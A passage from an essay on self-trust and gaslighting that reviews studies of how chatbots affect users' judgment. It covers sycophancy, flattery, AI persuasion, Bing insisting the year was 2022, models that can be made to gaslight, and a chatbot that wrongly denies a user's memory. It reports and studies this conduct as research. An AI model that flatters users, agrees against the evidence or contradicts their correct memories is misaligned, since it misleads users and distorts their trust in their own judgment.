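Ruth might do this, establish that her memory is excellent, and still apologise whenever her brother raises his voice. She would then need practice among people who take her seriously. According to El Kassar's *First Steps in an Epistemology of Collective Intellectual Self-Trust* (2022), consciousness-raising, civil rights and self-help groups can provide this.

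In a paper from the previous year, El Kassar had made a stronger claim, which Jones discusses. She argued that a *group* that trusts itself intellectually can protect its members from the effects of epistemic injustice and help them resist it. Members whom others routinely disbelieve find that the group respects them as inquirers, and together they can work out concepts they lacked. Carmita Wood's report of her boss's unwanted advances, for instance, led her and the women who heard it to create the term "sexual harassment". Anna might likewise have found words for her grief sooner among other women who had miscarried.

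El Kassar defined a group as having self-trust when its members believe they can trust the group's abilities and one another's, act accordingly, feel trust, and are aware that they share this attitude. The philosopher Matthew Congdon asked whether the group is then the one that trusts, the thing its members trust, or both. Jones thinks the group should be both, but that the definition describes only individuals who trust one another. Such trust may raise each person's self-trust without giving the group any.

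Jones argues that a group can trust itself only if it has views that are more than a tally of its members' views. Suppose three engineers vote on a pump. Ann thinks that it rattles, that rattling pumps are unsafe, and so that this pump is unsafe. Bea agrees that it rattles but thinks rattling is harmless. Cal thinks rattling pumps are unsafe but that this one doesn't rattle. Majorities therefore hold that the pump rattles, that rattling pumps are unsafe, and that this pump is safe. The group contradicts itself even though each engineer is consistent. To have a coherent view, the group needs a procedure that detects and resolves such conflicts, and the result may differ from what most members think about one of the questions.

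The group must also be able to examine its own methods. Jones describes a university committee that was developing policy on the justice claims of First Nation staff and students. At first it gave too little authority to lived experience. After listening to its First Nation members, it concluded that it could not trust itself and made itself more trustworthy by changing its membership and how it combined its members' views. A committee can have this kind of optimism without having feelings, because Jones explains optimism by what someone counts as a reason to reconsider, and a committee can be too quick or too slow to reopen a question.

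In her later paper, El Kassar answers that the group both trusts and is trusted, and that its members must recognise one another *as* members. People at a bus stop who happen to support the same football club therefore don't qualify. She also argues that group self-trust comes in degrees. Members of a Facebook group for people with long Covid believed one another's reports, but mostly as individuals, so the group's trust in itself was weak. Her account still locates a group's intellectual capacities in its members, and it is doubtful that this would satisfy Jones. The dispute matters less for Ruth than it might seem, since her confidence could recover among people who merely trust one another, but it does matter whether the group can notice its own mistakes.

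A bad group can raise its members' self-trust as effectively as a good one. The example of an incel whose online friends endorse his misogyny shows why Jones thinks only calibrated self-trust protects against injustice. El Kassar adds the example of Querdenken, a movement in Germany and Austria that disputed the reality of Covid-19. Its members trusted one another's claims about the pandemic and thought outsiders were victims of deception, so they could dismiss almost anything an outsider said. She calls a group's self-trust warranted if it doesn't rest on falsehoods and helps members find the truth, which requires room for dissent and ways of correcting errors. Regular mistakes count against a group's self-trust much more than occasional ones.

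Jones thinks one can often predict how reliable a group will be from who belongs to it and how it combines their views. If a guru has to approve everything, as in some alternative health communities, the group will do only modestly better than the guru would alone. A group will do better if it gives more weight to members with relevant expertise and lets others criticise them. The members should differ in experience but share the group's aims. A feminist group, for example, can ignore sexists but ought to include poor women, disabled women, trans women and women of colour.

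A simple calculation, not Jones's own, illustrates the point about gurus. Suppose eleven people each judge a type of question correctly 60% of the time, independently. If they vote, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but if they all copy one person, they will be right only 60% of the time. If each of them is right only 40% of the time, however, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. Jones calls her conditions fallible because a fair procedure can't make a group reliable when its members start from badly mistaken beliefs.

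The same conditions apply to support groups for people who have been gaslit. If Ruth describes her brother's denial and everyone immediately says that he is gaslighting her, she may feel more confident, but she will know no more about last spring. She would learn more if somebody asked exactly what he said. That question could hurt someone whose self-trust has collapsed, and she may first need people to believe her. But if nobody ever asks such questions, the group may teach its members the habit that Munch-Jurisic warns about.

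### What doctors can do

McLeod proposes ways for doctors to support their patients' self-trust. She thinks the usual informed consent procedure, in which a doctor lists the main risks and benefits and the patient signs a form, does little for it. Some bioethicists prefer a longer conversation in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. McLeod thinks this is better but still not enough, because a patient who has learned to doubt her judgment will not start using it just because someone invites her to.

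McLeod develops her proposals through the case of Lara, who is 37, pregnant for the first time after years of trying, and unsure whether to have prenatal tests. At the Canadian hospital whose figures McLeod used in the 1990s, a woman of Lara's age had a 1 in 227 chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Amniocentesis could diagnose it, but the procedure ended about 1 in 200 pregnancies. So if 10,000 women like Lara had the test, it would detect about 44 cases and cause about 50 losses. To choose, Lara also has to decide how bad each outcome would be. She would be raising the child alone while working. She expects some people to call her irresponsible if she refuses testing and others to call her heartless if she ends the pregnancy.

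Lara's obstetrician can't remove this double bind, but McLeod thinks she can make it easier for Lara to trust her own decision:

- She can support testing and refusal equally, and keep her own values on this question to herself.
- She can arrange counselling early in the pregnancy. In the clinics McLeod describes, women often had to decide about further tests in the same appointment in which they learned their screening results.
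- She can put Lara in touch with social workers and with parents of disabled children, since medical facts alone won't tell her whether she could cope.
- She can promise not to abandon Lara if she refuses advice, which Lee feared her doctors would do.

Equal support is not always right. McLeod thinks a doctor should recommend a drug that would greatly reduce the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her child. But even if Lara keeps doubting herself, her obstetrician shouldn't take over the decision, because the obstetrician knows less about Lara's life than Lara does. McLeod argues that doctors should trust their patients' ability to decide, or at least try to, since a patient can hardly trust an ability that her doctor doubts. Leefmann similarly sees empathy as a way to counter the harm that exclusion in health care does to patients as knowers.

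Doctors also need to find out why a patient is quiet. McLeod imagines Melissa, who left school after grade 9 and never raises her concerns at prenatal visits. Melissa trusts her judgment, but she is afraid of confirming her obstetrician's low opinion of uneducated people, so she accepts tests she doesn't want. McLeod compares this to Claude Steele's finding that anxiety about confirming a stereotype can lower black students' exam results. Exams are rather different from prenatal visits, but a doctor would still be wrong to take Melissa's silence for self-doubt. He could tell her that he doesn't expect her to choose testing, but he would have to avoid implying that she hadn't understood the choice. She might also find it easier to talk to a nurse.

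These proposals are sensible, but McLeod didn't test them. She spent about six months observing clinics, roughly one a week, and didn't interview patients. Researchers could compare clinics that adopt her suggestions with clinics that don't by asking patients some months later whether they feel the decision was their own.

McLeod also considers patients who trust themselves too much. One pregnant woman is sure she can cut down her smoking without help, although she has often tried to quit and failed. McLeod suggests what the philosopher Martin Benjamin calls "integrity-preserving" persuasion. The doctor reminds the woman of her earlier attempts and asks whether, given how much she cares about her own health and her baby's, she would prefer a method that is more likely to work. This criticism is specific and appeals to things the woman already knows and values. It will not work if the doctor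 is wrong about what she values, as he may be if she is too depressed to care about her health.

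## What AI systems do to users' confidence in their own judgment

Lara could now ask a chatbot about prenatal tests before seeing her obstetrician, and Ruth could ask one whether her brother's words last spring amounted to a promise. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write plausible replies from huge amounts of text. Researchers have begun to test how these replies affect people's judgment, but most of this research hasn't measured self-trust.

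A chatbot's reply could change what Ruth believes about last spring, how sure she is of that belief, or how far she trusts her own memory and judgment, including on matters she never discussed with the chatbot. These effects don't always occur together. If the chatbot convinces her with a good argument that her brother only offered to help if he could, she has changed her mind by weighing an argument and has no new reason to distrust her reasoning. If she simply accepts its answer because she thinks it knows best, she may be very sure of the answer but trust herself less than before. A researcher who asked only how sure she was of the answer would miss any loss of self-trust.

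### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied how conversations change beliefs. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with chatting about something unrelated, talking to paid online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, talking to elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and talking to AI systems by about 13. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

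The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much information they could produce. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Attitudes and donations don't measure self-trust. Someone who changes her mind about a policy may trust her judgment as much as before, and may even be pleased with how well she followed the discussion. But few people can check 294 words of claims in every reply, so she has to accept many of them unchecked. AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

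### When the user and the model disagree

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious for insisting to a user that the year was still 2022. The user could easily check the date, so the exchange probably lowered his opinion of Bing more than his opinion of himself. He would have found it harder to dismiss a chatbot that was usually right and contradicted him about something he couldn't check. In 2024, researchers found that language models could be made to gaslight, but this is weak evidence of how they usually behave.

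*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined what 14 models write when a user objects to an answer. The researchers prepared 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. After a model answered, they sent it a scripted objection saying that the claim was false, that it lacked evidence, that the model's reasoning was poor, that the answer contradicted established knowledge, that the model had no right to give advice, or that the advice could do harm. Each type of objection had a mild, a medium and a strong version.

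The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in under 2%. Their tone was far more accommodating. They apologised to, praised or sided with the user in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the disputed claim. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

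Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, also sorted all the replies into these categories, but it had trouble distinguishing softened claims from kept ones. Its labels for what had happened to the claim matched a human annotator's in 71% of a sample. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often, so the difficulty comes mainly from the categories.

No human users took part, so the experiment measured none of the three effects. But it suggests what users might learn from such replies. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so nearly all the objections to those answers were mistaken. Suppose Ruth wrongly tells a chatbot that it has the date of a treaty wrong. If it apologises and repeats the date, she may not realise that it has corrected her. If it agrees that it was wrong, she will think she knew better. In either case she learns less about how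 well she knows history than she would from a friend who told her she was wrong and showed her the date in a book.

This is very different from Gregory's treatment of Paula. Alnasser and colleagues did not count how often a reply blamed the user's memory or reasoning, but open resistance of any kind was rare. Their results provide little evidence about the situation most likely to cause unwarranted self-doubt, in which the user is right and the model won't change its answer, because only about 40 of the 980 first answers to factual questions were wrong.

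A user's self-doubt may also affect how he reads a reply. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scripted situations, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one. Participants readily noticed replies that claimed false authority, sounded overconfident or agreed with the user without basis. They often missed politeness, flattery and wordiness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. This was especially common when they were concentrating on a task, or relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment.

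Self-doubt therefore appears in this study as a reason people miss manipulation, and the researchers did not test whether manipulation also causes self-doubt. The two could reinforce each other, as in the calculation about Paula, where someone who started with less trust in her memory lost more of it. But the study can only suggest such a cycle, because its evidence is a few dozen people's comments on short written examples, mostly made without any personal stake in them.

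A chatbot can also mislead someone without contradicting her. In an experiment published in 2024, people who had watched a video of a crime formed more false memories when a chatbot asked them misleading questions about it than when they answered a survey. A false memory changes what a person believes, but it need not weaken her self-trust, because it feels much like a real one. Her self-trust is more likely to suffer if she later learns that the memory is false and starts to doubt her other memories.

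### Taking over an answer

People often consult a chatbot without already having an opinion that it could contradict. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task as part of her own thinking, such as by using a calculator.

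They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, always with a short explanation.

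Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People who worked alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% among those who worked alone, and was not significantly lower among chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle. Ratings averaged 82% when the chatbot was available and 78% when it was not, and were about the same whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers.

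Some of the extra confidence in the first experiment was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, 5 points more than people who worked alone. But their confidence was 12 points higher. If we read the ratings as estimates of how many answers were right, people working alone already overestimated themselves by about 20 points, and access to the chatbot raised this to about 26.

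"Surrender" may also be too strong a word for some of what happened. The faulty chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts people, and those who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought of 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot was careless to accept it in a puzzle known to be tricky, but she did not replace her judgment with the chatbot's. The best evidence that people gave up good judgments is that correct answers fell from 46% among those working alone to 32% among those using the faulty chatbot, since some of the people who followed it would presumably have found the right answer alone.

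In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate generally. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and people who enjoyed effortful thinking followed it less often.

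Shaw and Nave measured participants' answers, confidence in those answers and trust in AI, but not trust in their own reasoning. The results fit more than one account of that self-trust. A participant might have been confident because she thought the chatbot was good at puzzles, or because she thought she had solved them herself with a little help. To distinguish these, researchers could ask her how many puzzles she expects to get right in a second set without the chatbot, and then give her that set. If her confidence came from the chatbot, it should fall when she loses access to it. If it stays high, using the chatbot may have made her overestimate herself.

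### Declining to answer

On Jones's account, well-calibrated self-trust includes recognising when to withhold judgment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how AI advice affects people's willingness to do so. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The language model they used nearly always got these details wrong, because few people write about them online.

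In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect also appeared when the researchers displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries. People then declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

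In the second experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at about 30 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so they had a fairly accurate idea of how little they knew. With AI advice, their confidence rose to 76 and their share of correct answers fell to 10%.

Some participants in that experiment also gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Answering therefore made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. People without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, while people with AI got 17% right and declined 2%. If these are shares of all the questions, people without AI answered 46% wrongly and lost about 1 cent per question, and people with AI answered 81% wrongly and lost about 6 cents. The confidence of people with AI averaged 73.5, and someone that confident would expect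 to gain by answering. The payments could therefore do little to correct their behaviour as long as the advice made them so confident.

The payments did make people with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately. In a third experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question, which raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%. But people without AI declined 41% under the same conditions.

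Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong, to rule out the explanation that people were sensibly relying on a good source. Several more advanced models often answered the same questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest one. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't measure how often people receive it.

They also don't show whether people trusted themselves less. A participant who stopped saying "I don't know" after seeing an answer is more likely to have taken the AI's word for it, because she had no recollection of the film to trust, than to have come to trust her own recollection too much. Ruth might also take the AI's word about a film, but she remembers last spring, and people may not give up a memory as easily as they stop saying "I don't know."

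### Agreement and flattery

Users who defer to a chatbot at least hear something they don't already think. But chatbots also often agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If Ruth and then her brother each described the dispute about the rent to a sycophantic chatbot, it would probably agree with both of them. Both might feel more certain without having learned anything about last spring.

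Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this could happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose she has used the evidence she has seen to assign a probability to each of several hypotheses, and she tells the chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her hypothesis and give her a fair sample of new examples, and as these accumulated she would come to favour whichever hypothesis was closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses examples that her hypothesis would predict. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one raises her confidence in her hypothesis.

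Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over all the hypotheses such users might pick, the probability of each hypothesis after a new example is exactly what it was before:

E[*p(h | d₀, d₁)*] = *p(h | d₀)*

The users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each becomes surer of her own hypothesis because she keeps receiving examples that fit it.

A chatbot that picks examples to fit a user's guess can quickly make her too confident in it. Suppose she is trying to guess a rule for sequences of numbers. She thinks a narrow rule and a broad one are equally likely, and one in ten of the sequences the broad rule allows also fit the narrow one. If she sees a sequence chosen at random from those the true rule allows, and it fits the narrow rule, she should raise that rule's probability from 50% to 91%, because such a sequence is ten times as likely if the narrow rule is true. A second such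 sequence should raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot picked both sequences because they fit her guess, the narrow rule, she would have seen them whichever rule was true, and she should still be at 50%.

They tested this on 557 people with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and got another sequence from a chatbot. The chatbot chose sequences in different ways for different groups.

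| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to conflict with the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With either chatbot, participants became slightly more confident and rarely found the rule they were trying to guess. Far more people found it when shown random sequences, because these often contradicted mistaken guesses. Those contradictions also explain much of the fall in this group's confidence.

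In a fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, and 12% of them found the rule. So the harm seems to come less from praise than from a lack of examples that could prove a guess wrong. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or worse alone. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of the others. Finally, the task was an abstract game, and people may hold on to political or personal beliefs differently.

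Batista and Griffiths measured confidence in a particular guess, which can rise without a person thinking herself any better at guessing. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found in 2025 that after brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme attitudes, felt more certain, and rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. These ratings come closest to showing a change in self-trust, because they concern the participants themselves. A brief flattering conversation doesn't make anyone more intelligent, so if people's self-trust rises along with such ratings, it becomes less well calibrated.

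Batista and Griffiths also mention a study of personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje's participants rated sycophantic chatbots' replies as better, and Cheng's trusted the chatbots more and thought them less biased. People who prefer such a chatbot will presumably use it more, and have fewer conversations with friends who might tell them they are wrong.

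*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, uses the term "artificial confidence" for certainty that comes from how people and chatbots interact rather than from the quality of the evidence. Users ask leading questions, the chatbot writes a fluent reply that fits those questions, and users mistake the reply for independent confirmation. On this view, a person's overconfidence is partly relational because it depends on how her conversation partner responds, as it did for the insecure employee whose supervisor flattered her. The article argues for this view without new data, but it reports formal models in which mild sycophancy is enough to lead ideal reasoners into false confidence, including when they know the chatbot may be sycophantic.

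That last result occurs because a chatbot that is only sometimes sycophantic also gives good evidence, and a user can't easily tell which replies to ignore. If she knew that a friend always agreed with her, she could ignore what he said.

### Deference in real conversations

Experiments last minutes and mostly concern questions that participants have no personal interest in. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

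The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really her own, or to actions that didn't fit her values. The risk of false beliefs was the most common. Severe cases of it, such as an AI confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

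Some users relied heavily on a chatbot's judgment in place of their own. Some repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, got complete messages with instructions such as how many hours to wait, and apparently sent them with few changes. Others called the chatbot "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". Sharma and colleagues suggest that heavy dependence on a chatbot can be a sign that people trust their own judgment less.

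Deferring to a chatbot can weaken a person's trust in her own judgment, but a single conversation doesn't show whether the deference or the self-distrust came first. Someone who tells a chatbot that it knows better may have distrusted herself for years, and may say the same to her sister. The team didn't set out to measure loss of self-trust. They define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, values and actions in a given situation, and note that she may keep all her abilities. They also don't count deference as harmful in itself, since people often have good reason to defer.

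Some users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, writing that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Such regret shows that they had deferred to the chatbot when they would have done better to trust themselves. But it may also be a sign of recovering self-trust, because wishing they had followed their intuition implies that they now think it was worth following. The users who had lost the most self-trust might therefore express no regret.

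This resembles the problem with questionnaires about gaslighting, which would miss the most thoroughly deceived targets. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed many cases, partly because people who regret following advice may not go back to the chatbot to say so. Their ratings are also rough. The Claude model's ratings were within one level of the human raters' in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

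The team also studied conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. These conversations became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but possible reasons include changes in the models, in the kinds of people who rate conversations, and in how much users trust AI.

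### What would show a lasting loss of self-trust

None of the studies described here measured whether using AI lowers people's trust in their own judgment over months or years. Their participants mostly answered questions within a single session, and Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time. The findings on confidence cannot show this either, because a person could become more confident each time she used a chatbot while losing confidence in her ability to manage without one.

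*PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire for people who want to reflect on their use of AI, asks how often they turn to AI for a complex problem before thinking about it themselves. It also asks whether they find it harder than before to keep a long argument in mind without help. Someone who answers yes to the second question may have lost some of that ability, or she may be as able as ever but trust herself less, or she may be tired. Her answer is a judgment about her own mind, so it could be wrong in the same way as the judgments it is meant to assess.

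A better study would randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, for several months. Before and after, and again some weeks after they stopped, the researchers would give everyone tasks to do without AI. They would record how many answers were right and how many each person expected to get right. Suppose someone at first expects to get 70% right and does. The results could then separate several kinds of change:

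| Share she gets right afterwards | Share she expects to get right | What has probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | She has lost self-trust without losing ability |
| 50% | 50% | She has lost ability and has noticed |
| 50% | 70% | She has lost ability and now trusts herself too much |
| 70% | 85% | She now trusts herself too much, perhaps because of flattery |

Shaw and Nave cite research finding that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosing without it. If such a doctor came to trust herself less, her self-distrust would be accurate. She would need practice diagnosing without AI, and telling her to have more confidence would be bad advice.

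Some of the tasks should be unrelated to what people used the chatbot for. If Ruth had asked the chatbot to draft her client emails for six months, a loss of confidence in her writing would be a local effect. If she had also become quicker to give up her memory of last spring, her self-trust would have suffered more generally. Researchers could test this by having someone contradict a participant about a detail she remembered correctly, as in the experiment with couples, and recording whether she checks, gives way or stands by her memory.

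Researchers could also compare an ordinary chatbot with one that asks for the user's answer before giving its own. If people who used the second kind kept more of their self-trust and ability, that would be good evidence that handing over judgment had caused the other group's loss. Participants would have to keep using the version they were given, which may be difficult if they prefer the one that answers at once.

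## Gaslighting without intent, in institutions, politics and AI systems

Suppose Ruth uses a chatbot to keep track of her mother's affairs. Last spring she told it that her brother had agreed to pay half the rent, but it no longer has access to that conversation. When she asks about the agreement now, it replies that she never mentioned her brother and must be confusing him with someone else. She begins to wonder what is wrong with her memory. Nobody planned this, so whether it is gaslighting depends on whether gaslighting requires intent. Philosophers have mostly discussed that question with colleagues, doctors and politicians in mind.

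### The dispute over intent

Munch-Jurisic points out that the husband is openly malicious in the first televised version of Hamilton's play. Later writers extended the word "gaslighting" to people whose intentions are less clear. Abramson and Spear still define it partly by what the gaslighter is trying to do, although he may not admit this aim to himself.

Abramson also opposes applying the word to social arrangements. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, she writes that "people gaslight, social structures don't". She accepts that an unjust society can hide its workings from the people it harms, and that a gaslighter can exploit this. But she thinks calling the society itself a gaslighter draws attention away from the individuals responsible. Bagnoli also denies that gaslighting is a structural wrong, because she thinks it succeeds through emotional appeals from one person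 to another. Collier could unsettle Pat just by opening his newspaper because she loved him, whereas a company's rules about married women could not have hurt her in that way.

Philosophers regard the graduate student whose peers explained away her examples of discrimination as a clear victim of gaslighting, and Kirk-Giannini thinks his view explains why. Her story doesn't include her peers' intentions, and he thinks it would still be gaslighting if they had contradicted her only to be contrary. His view may also be easier to apply, since one can recognise gaslighting without establishing anyone's motives. Abramson could reply that the peers had an aim they were unaware of, such as making an uncomfortable complaint go away. That may be true, but if unconscious aims count, it is hard to say what would show that someone had no such aim.

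Stark distinguishes gaslighting that has an aim, like Norm's, from what she calls epistemic gaslighting, in which prejudice leads someone to dismiss a person's report of a wrong. She borrows an example from McKinnon. Victoria, a trans woman, tells her colleague Susan that another colleague, James, kept using the wrong pronoun for her at a department function. Susan, who has absorbed a stereotype of trans women as overemotional, says that James would never do that and that Victoria misheard him because she expects to hear the wrong pronoun everywhere. McKinnon adds that Susan considers herself an ally, which makes her reaction more of a betrayal.

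Stark thinks this second concept misses the aim of the widespread refusal to believe women who accuse men. Because the refusal discourages other women from speaking, and so makes it easier for men to harm them, she concludes that this is its aim. But a practice can benefit a group without anyone intending it to, so the pattern is weaker evidence of an aim than Norm's behaviour.

Susan's case also weakens Abramson's argument about responsibility. Victoria can reasonably blame Susan for dismissing her carelessly, just as people blame a driver who didn't look before turning. Dropping the requirement of intent therefore doesn't excuse anyone when there is a particular person to blame. It is less clear whom to blame when the cause is a society or an institution.

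### Structural and medical gaslighting

*White Feminist Gaslighting* (Berenstain, 2020) defines structural gaslighting as conceptual work that functions to hide the connections between oppression and the harm it produces. For example, someone might blame a group's poor health on its members' choices without mentioning how hospitals treat them. Even someone with good intentions can do this, because the definition depends on the work's function.

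Berenstain's main example is Miranda Fricker's book on epistemic injustice. On Fricker's account, people came to understand sexual harassment when Carmita Wood's group named it in the 1970s. Berenstain objects that women of colour had been analysing harassment for as long as they had suffered it, and that Fricker explains harassment by sexism alone. Berenstain also criticises Fricker's discussion of Joe, a man who tells the police that another man is stalking him. The police don't take him seriously, and Fricker calls this injustice incidental. Berenstain replies that it results from a widespread myth that men can't be victims of stalking or sexual violence.

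These criticisms of Fricker are serious, but a black woman who reads her book may simply conclude that Fricker left something out. Berenstain's definition doesn't require anyone to doubt herself, so its connection with self-trust is less direct. If people never learn why others keep mistreating them, they may decide that they are doing something wrong. Berenstain suggests that a feminism that claims to speak for all women can have this effect, because it implies that a woman whose life doesn't fit the theory must have misunderstood her own experience.

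Bailey's *On Gaslighting and Epistemic Injustice* (2020) introduces a group of articles in *Hypatia* that includes Berenstain's. Another of them, Ruíz's *Cultural Gaslighting*, treats the mental abuse of women of colour and Indigenous women as something settler colonial societies systematically produce, rather than as chance encounters with cruel individuals. Gaile Pohlhaus, whom Berenstain quotes, defines gaslighting in a way that is closer to the concerns of people who study self-trust. She says it occurs when "a person, practice, image, or institution" puts unwarranted pressure on someone to doubt her own perception. The word "unwarranted" is essential because a correct diagnosis of dementia also pressures a patient to doubt herself.

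Bailey describes medical gaslighting as health professionals downplaying or silencing what marginalised patients report about their illnesses. For example, the false belief that black people tolerate pain better than others affects how doctors treat their pain. Suppose a doctor learned this belief from a training manual and sincerely tells a black patient that her pain can't be as bad as she says. The intent view counts him as ignorant and prejudiced but not as gaslighting her, whereas Pohlhaus's definition counts him, and perhaps the manual too, as gaslighting her. Replacing him with someone who has read the same manual would not help the next patient, which is why Bailey wants attention to shift from bad doctors to policies and training.

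Bagnoli could still be right about how the doctor affects this patient. Many doctors say the same thing because of the manual, but she believes it partly because she trusts her doctor.

Bailey also reports Christine Wieseler's argument about disability. Many bioethicists assume that disabled people have a lower quality of life. When disabled people say that their lives are good, sceptics may suppose that they have unknowingly lowered their expectations. Like Norm, these sceptics attribute a judgment to a supposed defect in the person who makes it. People do sometimes lower their expectations, but a fair critic would need evidence, other than her contentment, that this particular person had done so.

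Manne (2023) argues that gaslighting can make people feel morally defective as well as irrational, and that recognising this helps make sense of purely structural cases. For example, a new mother who keeps reading that good mothers don't resent their exhaustion may decide that she is selfish, even though nobody has contradicted her. She might still trust her memory and reasoning, but she would doubt her motives, and Govier counts confidence in one's motives as part of self-trust.

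### Post-truth politics

The philosopher Natascha Rietdijk extends the idea to politicians in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting*. She discusses three kinds of rhetoric:

- Introducing counter-narratives. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and media claimed at various times that the plane had been full of dead bodies, that the real target was Vladimir Putin's plane, and that a Ukrainian jet had shot it down. Someone who can't choose among such stories may doubt that she is able to find out the truth.
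- Discrediting critics. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro fired the head of the agency that tracked deforestation, and claimed that its figures were meant to harm the country's name. People who had trusted the agency may begin to doubt their ability to tell whom to trust.
- Denying plain facts. Donald Trump suggested for years that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, then blamed Hillary Clinton's campaign for starting the controversy. People who remember what he said may wonder whether they misunderstood him.

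Following Zagzebski, Rietdijk thinks that people who trust their faculties also trust that their surroundings suit those faculties. But a person can lose trust in her surroundings and still trust herself, as a driver in thick fog still trusts her eyesight. Rietdijk accepts that suspending judgment is often the best response to contradictory stories, and that some people trust themselves more when a politician attacks their opponents. But she thinks doubt about one subject can spread to other subjects, especially if the speaker has authority and many people repeat what he says. This is plausible, but her cases describe what politicians said without showing whether it changed what their audiences thought of themselves.

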